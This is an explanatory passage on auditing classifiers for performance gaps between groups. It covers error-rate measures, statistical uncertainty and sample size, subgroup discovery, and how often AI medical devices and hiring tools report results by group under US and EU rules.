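Balanced accuracy over everyone is a poor way to see a gap between groups but a fairly good way to avoid choosing a model with a very bad cell. This is probably because the worst cell usually belongs to the class on which the model is less accurate, so improving accuracy on that class helps the cell too. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with a less extreme smallest cell, all the measures lost between 1.5 and 3.2 points.

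A minimum also doesn't show which cell produced it, and it falls as the number of cells grows, because each extra cell adds another chance of a bad result. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests averaging the three worst groups instead. In its most diverse setting, choosing models by that average almost always gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set than the alternatives, including choosing by worst-group accuracy.

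### Gaps in TPR and FPR

The most direct way to compare groups is to subtract their error rates. Tomar defines the equalized-odds gap as the larger of two differences, the highest group TPR minus the lowest and the highest group FPR minus the lowest. The gap is 47 points for classifier 2 and 27 points for classifier 3, and the TPR difference is the larger one for both. An auditor should also report the two differences separately, because the gap includes only the larger one, and TPR and FPR differences harm different people.

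Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, studied how six such gaps behave when classes or groups are unequal in size. They listed all 553,270,671 possible results of a classifier on 56 cases in two groups, treated each as equally likely, and calculated the gaps for each. Gaps in TPR and precision responded strongly to class imbalance, while the gap in accuracy was more stable. That stability is a weak reason to prefer the accuracy gap, since classifier 3 has none. Some gaps are undefined in certain cases, because a group without positives has no TPR and a group in which the classifier flags nobody has no precision.

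A gap can shrink because results get worse for the better-off group. Suppose a hospital ignored about two thirds of classifier 2's flags in group A, chosen at random. A's TPR would fall from 72% to 25%, the same as B's, and the equalized-odds gap would fall from 47 points to 8. Another 423 sick people in A would go undiagnosed, and nobody in B would be better off.

Tomar found something close to this in experiments on four prediction tasks from US census survey data, with groups defined by race, sex and the two combined. One method sets separate thresholds for each group to equalize the odds, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in both the whole population and the worst combined group. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. Tomar explains that the method must pick a TPR and FPR that every group can reach, so the group with the weakest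 ROC curve limits the choice.

When this method narrowed a race or sex gap, it kept overall accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of cases, so an audit that compared only equally accurate models would have rejected most of these cases. In 94.2% of all cases where the method narrowed a race or sex gap, either the gap between the combined groups grew or the worst combined group lost accuracy. For comparison with chance, rerunning the ordinary model with another random seed, which also changed the sampled data, gave 55.0% by the same test. Among the few cases with nearly unchanged accuracy, the rate was 61.7%, which is not distinguishable from 55.0%.

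One safeguard against levelling down is to require a minimum TPR in every group, such as 70%, instead of equal TPRs. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can do this. Classifier 2 already meets that minimum in A, so it can only satisfy the requirement by finding more of B's sick people. This may cause more false alarms in B, which the toolkit can limit by also requiring a minimum precision. Reporting each group's rates next to the gap also shows levelling down, without any special method.

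Even when nobody has manipulated a gap, it can be misleading. Pfohl and colleagues point out that if the test set is a skewed selection of people, both comparisons between groups and their own reweighting check can mislead unless the auditor knows how those people were selected.

### The threshold in use and the others

Groups' error rates matter most at the threshold actually in use, because that threshold determines who is flagged or missed. At a threshold of 0.80, the British police software's false matches disproportionately affected Black women. At 0.90, the false matches disappeared, but the software missed more Black men than any other group. An audit at only one of these thresholds would not have revealed both problems.

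Comparing groups at other thresholds helps locate the cause. If two groups have the same ROC curve but different error rates at the shared threshold, the model ranks people equally well in both, and separate thresholds could equalize the rates. If group B's curve lies below group A's, no threshold will give B the error rates that A can have, and the model needs better information or training. Because the ROC curve does not show thresholds, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* favors a plot with the threshold on the horizontal axis and the error rates on the vertical one. A version with a line for each group would show how much the gaps depend on the threshold.

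The same guide recommends net benefit, which builds the harm of each error into the score:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of people and t is the threshold. A surgeon who operates when the risk of ovarian cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. In group B, the measure gives these results per 1,000 people:

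| Harm of a false alarm, relative to the benefit of finding a case | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 67 | 16 | 43 |
| Equal | 43 | −56 | 43 |
| Twice as great | 16 | −137 | 43 |

Classifier 1 serves group B best if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, and classifier 3 does if a false alarm does twice as much harm as a miss. Net benefit works for comparing classifiers within one group. Its maximum is the group's base rate, so a classifier can have a lower net benefit in one group than in another without serving that group worse.

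| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The total number of errors | Errors on a rare class or in a small group |
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | Neglect of the rare class | Any weakness in a small group |
| Balanced accuracy, by group | A group with high error rates | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms |
| F1 | Few cases found, or many false alarms among the flags | Small groups when pooled; base-rate differences when split by group |
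| AUROC, by group | Poor ranking within a group | Scores that are too high or too low for the whole group |
| AUPRC | False alarms among the highest scores | Poor ranking of low-scoring positives, often in groups with low base rates |
| Worst-group accuracy (by cell) | A cell with a high error rate | Low precision, and which cell is the worst |
| Precision, by group | Unreliable flags | Missed positives |
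| TPR and FPR gaps | Unequal misses and false alarms | Error rates that are equally bad, or a better-off group made worse |
| Calibration, by group | Risks set too high or too low for a group | Weak separation of positives from negatives |
| Net benefit, by group | Which classifier serves a group best, given the harm of each error | Differences between groups with unequal base rates |

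## Small groups and unknown groups

The three invented classifiers differ most in group B's TPR, which is the least certain figure in the example because it comes from only 100 sick people. In real audits, too, the largest gaps are often in the cells with the fewest cases. Some groups that a classifier serves badly may not appear in the records.

### How uncertain a small cell is

A test set is a sample of people, and another sample would give slightly different error rates. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. A common choice for percentages is the Wilson interval. If a classifier finds a share p̂ of n positives, the interval contains every true rate p that satisfies

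|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error, which shrinks as n grows. For classifier 1 the intervals are:

| Measure | Cases | Measured value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 10,000 | 94.3% | 93.8% to 94.7% |
| FPR in A | 8,100 | 3.0% | 2.7% to 3.4% |
| TPR in A | 900 | 70.0% | 66.9% to 72.9% |
| FPR in B | 900 | 3.0% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| TPR in B | 100 | 70.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% |

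The interval for B's TPR is almost 20 times as wide as the one for overall accuracy. Classifier 2 has a TPR of 25% in B, with an interval from 17.5% to 34.3%. One hundred positives are enough to show that classifier 2 is much worse for B than classifier 1, but not to measure either classifier's TPR in B precisely.

Many audits have less data. Ganesh's 65 networks differed by almost ten points on older Asian faces, of which there were only 52 or 104. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines whether audit results change when a computer carries out the same calculations differently. It includes a comparison of TPRs by race in a diabetes data set, where the two groups have 43 and 31 positives (hospital stays followed by a readmission). With 31 positives and a TPR near 50%, the interval extends about 17 points in each direction. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the stays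 come from only 38 and 24 patients and a classifier is likely to make the same mistake on one patient's repeated stays.

The same work tested whether gaps between groups exceeded a limit of 0.05. In 17 of these tests the interval contained the limit, and six of those results changed when the computer did the arithmetic differently. None of the 43 results whose interval excluded the limit changed.

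### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a gap that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of declaring a gap where there is none. Suppose the true TPR is 70% in A and 60% in B. The standard error of the measured gap is

SE = √(0.70 × 0.30/n_A + 0.60 × 0.40/n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of positives in each group. The test declares a gap when the measured difference is more than 1.96 SE. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them are higher than a point 0.84 SE below it. The true gap must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 SE. Setting 2.80 SE equal to 0.10 and squaring both sides gives

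0.21/n_A + 0.24/n_B = 0.10²/2.80² = 0.001276.

If the auditor samples the same number of positives from each group, they need n = 0.45/0.001276, or about 350 per group. In a random sample where B makes up a tenth of the cases and the base rates are equal, A has nine times as many positives as B. Replacing n_A with 9 × n_B gives n_B = 0.263/0.001276, or about 210. B's positives are 1% of the sample, so the auditor needs about 21,000 cases in total.

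Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample:

| TPR in B (70% in A) | B's positives, random sample | All cases, random sample | All cases, equal numbers from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| 60% | 210 | 21,000 | 7,100 |
| 65% | 790 | 79,000 | 27,500 |

With the 10,000 cases in the three-classifier example, the chance of detecting a ten-point gap is only about 50%. The gap would need to be about 15 points for that chance to reach 80%.

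An audit that finds no significant gap may therefore mean very little. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, note that an audit can produce this result whether the groups are equal or one of them is too small for the test to detect a gap. They ran audits on simulated patients, with 16 diseases and 15 attributes such as income and insurance. The number of diseases in which an attribute's gap reached significance correlated only moderately with the size of the gap (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect. An auditor who reports that smallest detectable gap lets readers judge how much a finding of no significant gap means.

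### Oversampling and reweighting

The last column of the table shows why auditors oversample small groups. Taking half of the test cases from B instead of a tenth cuts the total number needed from 21,000 to about 7,100. Oversampling doesn't bias either group's estimated TPR or FPR, as long as the auditor picks people at random within each group.

It does distort any figure that pools the groups. If 5,000 of the 10,000 cases come from B, classifier 2 looks 89.9% accurate instead of 94.3%. Weights correct this:

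weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

Each case from A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each case from B a weight of 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 0.9 × 95.4% + 0.1 × 84.4%, which is 94.3% again. The overall estimate is slightly less certain, with a margin of error of about 0.53 points instead of 0.45, because fewer cases come from the large group.

When positives are rare, an auditor with labelled records can oversample them too. The auditor must then base the weights on the share of each combination of group and label, and get the base rates from another source, because the sample no longer reflects them. In their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built a test set this way from 41,168 chest X-rays. They drew up to 35 positives for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, 1,757 images in total.

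Their network wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy at significantly different rates in different racial groups, which agrees with the 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Its AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups. The ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each, as the pattern of errors in the earlier study had suggested. With samples of this size, though, a significance test could easily miss a moderate difference in AUROC.

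Weighting can't correct a sample that is unrepresentative within a cell. If the only sick people in the records are those doctors diagnosed, the measured TPR applies only to those people, however many the auditor includes.

### Testing many groups

Every extra group adds a chance of a false finding. If an auditor tests 20 groups that are all equally well served, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant gap at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The measured gap between the best and worst groups also tends to grow with the number of groups. With ten groups of 100 positives each and a true TPR of 70% in all of them, the highest measured TPR exceeds the lowest by about 14 points on average.

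The usual remedy is a stricter standard for each test. A test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the groups were really equal. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Three common corrections give different answers:

| Correction | Rule | Groups with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Every p-value must be at most 0.05/5 | 1 |
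| Holm–Bonferroni | The smallest must be at most 0.05/5, the next 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest p-value that is at most 0.05 × its rank/5, and accept it and all smaller ones | 4 |

The first two limit the chance of any false finding to 5%. The third limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits a first screening whose results the auditor will check again. Stricter rules require larger samples. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, detecting the gap between 60% and 70% takes about 39,000 random cases instead of 21,000.

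Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing every pair among 20 groups takes 190 tests, while comparing each group once with people outside it takes 20. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with people who differ on every attribute that defines it, so they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. They also let the user set a minimum group size, and they warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results.

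Auditors often look at early results before deciding which cases to label next, because labelling is expensive and they want to concentrate on whatever seems to be going wrong. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when used this way. An auditor who checks the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually find a gap even where none exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that work like a series of bets against the system.

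Suppose a developer claims a TPR of at least 70% in every group. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each positive by

(probability of the result if the TPR is 50%) / (probability if it is 70%).

A miss multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and a correct flag multiplies it by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks it or switches between groups, so reaching 20 is good evidence against the claim. If the auditor keeps drawing from a group with a true TPR of 50%, the stake takes about 35 positives on average to reach 20. The test can show that some group falls short of a fixed standard, but it does not measure the gap between groups. A pass is weak evidence that every group meets the standard unless the auditor was good at finding weak groups.

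### Partial pooling

Partial pooling makes the estimates for small groups less erratic by combining each group's own result with the average across groups:

estimate = w × group's measured TPR + (1 − w) × average TPR, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true TPRs between groups and s is the standard error of the group's measured TPR. A large group keeps nearly all of its own result, while a tiny group moves most of the way to the average. In this example, the average TPR is 70%, τ is 8 points, and each group has a measured TPR of 50%:

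| Positives in the group | Weight on its own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 62% |
| 100 | 75% | 55% |
| 400 | 92% | 52% |

Across many groups, the pooled estimates are usually closer to the truth than the raw ones. In an audit, though, pooling can hide a real failure, because it will make a high error rate in a small group look lower than it is. The auditor also has to estimate τ from the groups themselves, which works poorly when there are only two or three. Reporting the raw and pooled figures together, each with an interval, keeps the high raw error rate visible.

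Adu Bonsu used a version of this method in a secondary analysis of the intensive-care subgroups, combining each subgroup's estimate with the average for its attribute. The paper recommends pooling only as an interim measure for a group that looks vulnerable, with collecting more data or restricting the model's use as alternatives.

### Crossed attributes

A classifier can treat men and women equally, and young and old people equally, and still fail young women. The four cells in this example have the same number of positives:

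| TPR | Under 50 | 50 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Men | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). Real gaps are usually not hidden so completely. In the British police test, the false positive rate for Black people was high even with men and women combined, although nearly all the false matches were of women.

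Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical as their number grows. If each attribute has two values and an auditor can fix or ignore each one, four attributes make 80 groups and ten make 59,048. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a large family of such groups for the worst violation is computationally hard in the worst case, although a practical approximation worked in their experiments.

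They also multiplied each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that tiny groups would not dominate. A group with 1% of the people and a 30-point gap scores 0.3 points, while a group with 30% of the people and a 5-point gap scores 1.5. A single limit on this score can therefore miss a severe failure in a small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that a fixed limit on such a score for selection-rate gaps did not consistently identify violations among crossed groups in the COMPAS and Adult data. It instead proposes tests that adjust to each group's size.

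Defining subgroups by more attributes also leaves fewer patients in each one. In a test set of about 50,000 admissions, 75% of Adu Bonsu's subgroups defined by one attribute had enough patients for a reliable comparison of the two models, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. When Adu Bonsu simulated subgroups of 25 patients with no difference between the models, the procedure still detected a difference 61% of the time.

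In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise for checking whether simulated survey respondents resemble real ones. Researchers would cross only the two or three attributes that matter most to the decision, and choose them before looking at the results. The same rule would suit a classifier audit.

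### Groups without labels

Many records lack the attributes an auditor needs, so one option is to predict them. Even good predictions can make a gap between groups look smaller, because the people wrongly moved out of a large group can make up a large share of those assigned to a small one. Suppose a program guesses the group correctly for 95% of the people in each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. It labels 95 of the 100 sick people in B as B, but it also labels 45 of the 900 sick people in A as B. Classifier 2's TPR of 25% in B would then appear to be 40%.

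In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for medical images by predicting probabilities for attributes such as the patient's age and the image's quality, instead of definite labels. They correct these probabilities using a small set of images with known attributes. They tested the corrected probabilities with five training methods on three data sets. Worst-group accuracy rose by 1 to 18 points in 14 of the 15 combinations and fell by 3 points in the other. Balanced accuracy fell in four combinations.

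The problem is harder to detect when nobody thought to record the group. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this "hidden stratification" in a 2020 paper on medical imaging. A class such as "collapsed lung" can contain several kinds of case under a single label. In one public collection of chest X-rays, most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it. A network's AUROC for the condition was 0.94 in patients with a drain and 0.77 in those without one. The overall AUROC of 0.87 hid the network's weaker performance on untreated patients, the ones a doctor most needs it to find.

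### Searching for weak groups

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested an automatic search on a network that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on 178,684 images.
2. Describe each image in a separate validation set of 22,263 by the network's prediction and by features from CLIP, a general-purpose model that learned from images and text.
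3. Group the validation images into 15 clusters with similar features and predictions. This step doesn't use the true diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on images that nobody has labelled.
4. Assign each of 22,281 test images to a cluster, and use the true diagnoses to measure the error rates there.

The network was 87% accurate overall, but its TPR was only 47%. Some clusters were very different:

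| Images | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 6% |
| Cluster A0, mostly men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 5% |
| Cluster A14, many with tubes or other devices | 91% | 15% | 2% |
| Cluster A10, many with pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 24% |
| Cluster A5, images that the network rates as positive | 61% | 98% | 98% |

The network has above-average accuracy on A0 and A14, although it misses at least 85% of the sick patients in them. The TPR for A0 is uncertain by about ten points, but even the top of that range is far below 47%.

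Bissoto and colleagues compared each cluster with all the other test images and applied a Bonferroni correction. The TPR differed significantly in 7 of the 15 clusters, the FPR in 10 and accuracy in 11. Among 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray, the TPR differed significantly in 6 and accuracy in 8. TPRs ranged from 39% to 60% across the recorded groups and from 10% to 98% across the clusters.

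These gaps appeared in images that weren't used to form the clusters, so overfitting the clusters doesn't explain them. But the validation and test images come from the same collection, so the method may find different clusters, or smaller gaps, at another hospital.

The clustering method also causes part of the spread. It uses the network's own predictions, so it tends to group images with high scores, and a cluster of flagged images necessarily has a high TPR and a high FPR. A5 is the clearest case. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, differed significantly only in A5, and it tends to be low in any group where the scores are nearly the same.

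The clusters aren't always easy to interpret. Recorded attributes explained many of them, particularly the view and the presence of medical devices. But A4 and A14 had similar descriptions even though their TPRs were 39% and 15%. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical data, the gaps were about as large but the groups changed. Four clusters were now associated with lung disease.

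Labels from the search may help with training. Using group DRO to protect cluster A10 raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so this gain could be due to chance.

### Rules for weak groups, and how they hold up

A cluster can be difficult to describe to a doctor. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) search recorded characteristics instead, which produces groups such as "patients over 70 with low blood pressure". Their "unfairness tree" sorts patients by one characteristic and compares curves showing how quickly actual and predicted deaths accumulate along the list. If predictions are equally good everywhere, the curves coincide. The program shuffles the patients 500 times to see how large a difference chance would produce, splits the patients on the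 characteristic with the strongest evidence of a difference, and repeats the process within each part.

Neher and Wolfson applied a tree-based method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from a trial in the 1990s. The models' AUROCs were all between 0.78 and 0.82, but the method still found large groups with inaccurate predicted risks, most of them defined by three or more characteristics. For example, one model underestimated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had longer-lasting chest pain and no earlier cardiovascular disease. Neher and Wolfson set aside a fifth of the patients to test the findings. The sizes of the gaps in these patients correlated strongly with the original ones for calibration, TPR and precision, especially after they excluded groups of fewer than 50.

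Simulations with known answers show what such a search can miss. With 1,000 patients and no real gap, the tree wrongly split them in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. With a large error in the predicted risks, it found at least one of the characteristics responsible in 92% of runs but the correct combination in only 29%. When the researchers distorted the scores of actual positives only, which is closer to a TPR gap, the tree detected something in 17% of runs. They had set the tree to look for errors in predicted risk and did not simulate a version designed for TPR.

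General-purpose AI models can also do the searching. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict the outcome of a stroke. In a third of the copies, the flaw made the predicted risk too low for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could only ask each model for predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A program the researchers wrote for the task found all 24.

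The AI model also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 reports against the audited model, and 60% of them failed the test. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described features the model did not have.

Liu and Yang also asked for unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, such as a risk factor with a surprising effect, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 relationships, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. These relationships described patients rather than gaps in error rates between groups, so the 11% is not a success rate for finding weak groups. Among the relationships that passed a check on the original training data, 33% held up, about the same as for a standard statistical scan after the same check.

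## How often results are reported by group, and what rules require

Comparing a classifier's results for men and women takes little more than a record of each person's sex, but the makers of most AI medical devices publish no such comparison. The fullest records come from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts a summary of the evidence for each device it clears for sale.

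### What the US summaries contain

Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined the records of 692 devices. Of these records, 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, 18.4% gave their ages, and fewer than 1% gave any socioeconomic information. A record can list participants' ages without giving an error rate for any age group.

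Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted the summaries that covered performance by group. They studied 691 devices cleared by July 2023, which is almost the same set, and found 60:

| Performance reported separately by | Devices | Share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Any attribute | 60 | 8.7% |
| Sex | 49 | 7.1% |
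| Age | 37 | 5.4% |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | 2.5% |
| Body mass index | 5 | 0.7% |
| Skin tone | 1 | 0.1% |

The share rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared since. In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency and better monitoring of bias, which may have helped. But Lin and colleagues add that companies that assessed bias typically did not make the results public, so some of the 60 summaries may mention an assessment without giving its figures.

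Most summaries give no error rates, either overall or by group. Only 24% state a TPR, 22% state a true negative rate (1 minus the FPR), and 5% state accuracy. Part of the reason is that 97% of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route. This route requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not always require independent clinical evidence.

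*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to 903 devices listed by August 2024. The FDA's records report a clinical performance study for 505 of them. The records include information on sex subgroups for 28.7% of those 505 devices and on age subgroups for 23.2%, or 16% and 13% of all 903. These shares are higher than Lin and colleagues', but they seem to include summaries that describe the men and women in the study without reporting results for each.

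Descriptions of participants are more common in recent summaries. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices, all from 2024. Of these, 43.5% came with data on participants' sex and 15.5% with data on race or ethnicity.

### Published studies

Companies and hospitals also test devices in journal articles. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products on patients:

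| | Gave the size of each group | Gave results for each group | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The 77 studies that gave both are 14% of the total and cover 52 of the products. Results without group sizes are of limited use, because a reader cannot tell whether a ten-point gap comes from 20 patients or 2,000.

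Newer studies were more likely to describe their patients but not clearly more likely to report results by group. The odds of reporting results by group rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a 95% interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Studies that the manufacturer paid for were about as likely to report them as other studies, although the interval runs from half the odds to almost double.

Walston and colleagues used the bound from the arithmetic of equal accuracy to show how low a group's TPR could be when results by group are missing. Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, had an average TPR of 84% across its studies. If women make up 47% of the positives, their TPR could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, the median share of Asian patients in the data sets, it could be zero. The calculation uses each group's share of the patients, which equals its share of the positives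 only if base rates are equal. These figures are lower limits, not estimates. Lunit's product is also unusually well studied, with 34 studies, 16 of which gave some results by group. More than half of the 252 products had only one study of any kind.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the roughly 20 products approved in Japan gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity in its package insert. Three of the inserts did compare scanner brands. One lung nodule detector found 65% of nodules on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

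### Tests that stay private

These surveys count only what companies and researchers published, so they cannot show how many companies tested by group without publishing the results, or how large the gaps were. Lin and colleagues note that an FDA summary may leave out material the company gave the agency. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which covers devices listed by December 2025, acknowledges that it may miss validation studies that manufacturers ran internally.

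Surveys of public documents can miss important private tests. British police leaders knew about the bias in their face search software more than a year before the government published the laboratory's figures, and a survey during that year would have found no public results by group for that software. The rise in reporting since 2021 may likewise mean that companies are testing more, or only that they are publishing more of what they test.

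### Why developers may not report by group

Documents don't record why a result is missing. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Michael Madaio and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They had trouble choosing performance measures, deciding which groups to compare and collecting suitable data. Business priorities also tended to favour customers over marginalized groups. This small sample may not be typical of medical device makers, but the difficulty of collecting data also appears in the medical literature.

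Walston and colleagues calculated that a test of tuberculosis software needs 139 men and 139 women with the disease to measure a TPR of about 90% to within five points for each sex. If 10% of the patients have tuberculosis, the test needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women, and 14 of the 21 tuberculosis data sets may be too small. Even 139 positives of each sex would give 80% power only to detect a gap of about 12 points, such as 90% against 78%. In the FDA summaries that stated a sample size, the median was 300 people. A test of that size could include 139 positives of each sex only if at least 278 people had the disease.

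Privacy law is another obstacle. European Union law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if they meet strict conditions:

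- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.

The ban on sharing could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat a test, and the deletion rule could force a developer to collect the data again after a later update. Such rules might help explain missing results by ethnicity, but they do not explain why more than nine in ten of the US summaries that Lin and colleagues read lack results by sex or by age.

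### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools and medical devices. *Article 13* (European Commission's online edition) requires the maker to state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, "when appropriate", its performance for "specific persons or groups of persons".

Annex IV covers the technical documentation that the maker prepares for national authorities and the bodies that assess products. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" alongside overall accuracy, this time without the qualifier "when appropriate". The European Union's *Annex IV* (2024) also requires the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", along with signed and dated test reports. Smaller firms may supply this information in a simplified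 form that the Commission is to design, and that form will determine how much detail they must give.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

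In the three-classifier example, reporting accuracy for each group would reveal the problem with classifier 2, which is 11 points less accurate in group B than in group A. This assumes the maker reports group B separately, and neither passage lists the groups to compare. Classifier 3 has the same accuracy in both groups, so its problem would not show up if the maker measured accuracy as the share of correct answers. The maker would reveal the problem by choosing the TPR as a metric, which the text allows but does not require.

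### New York City's hiring audits

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) already bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. Under the final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023), the audit must calculate a selection rate, the share of applicants that the tool selects, for each sex and each race or ethnicity category that employers report to the federal government. According to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the audit must also give impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

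According to the National Law Review, the published results must also include the number of applicants in each category and the number left out because their category is unknown. These counts show how small each group is and how many group labels are missing. Readers cannot get this information from most of the medical documents.

The audit does not have to include error rates. If the three classifiers screened job applicants instead of patients, with "positive" meaning a suitable applicant, the figures would be:

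| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate in A | 9.7% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Selection rate in B | 9.7% | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| Lower impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

New York's audit would not expose classifier 2, because its many false positives in B offset its low TPR there. Its ratio is 0.85, and US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The audit would expose classifier 3, which has a ratio of 0.44 but would pass a plain comparison of accuracy under the EU rules.

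A low ratio does not always mean unequal error rates, though. If 30% of applicants in A and 10% in B were suitable, a tool with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 3% in both groups would have a ratio of 0.42, almost the same as classifier 3's.

Selection rates have a practical advantage, because an auditor can calculate them from the employer's records. To calculate error rates, the auditor would also need to know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, which the employer never finds out. Makers of hiring tools in the EU will face the same problem when they have to document accuracy for each group.
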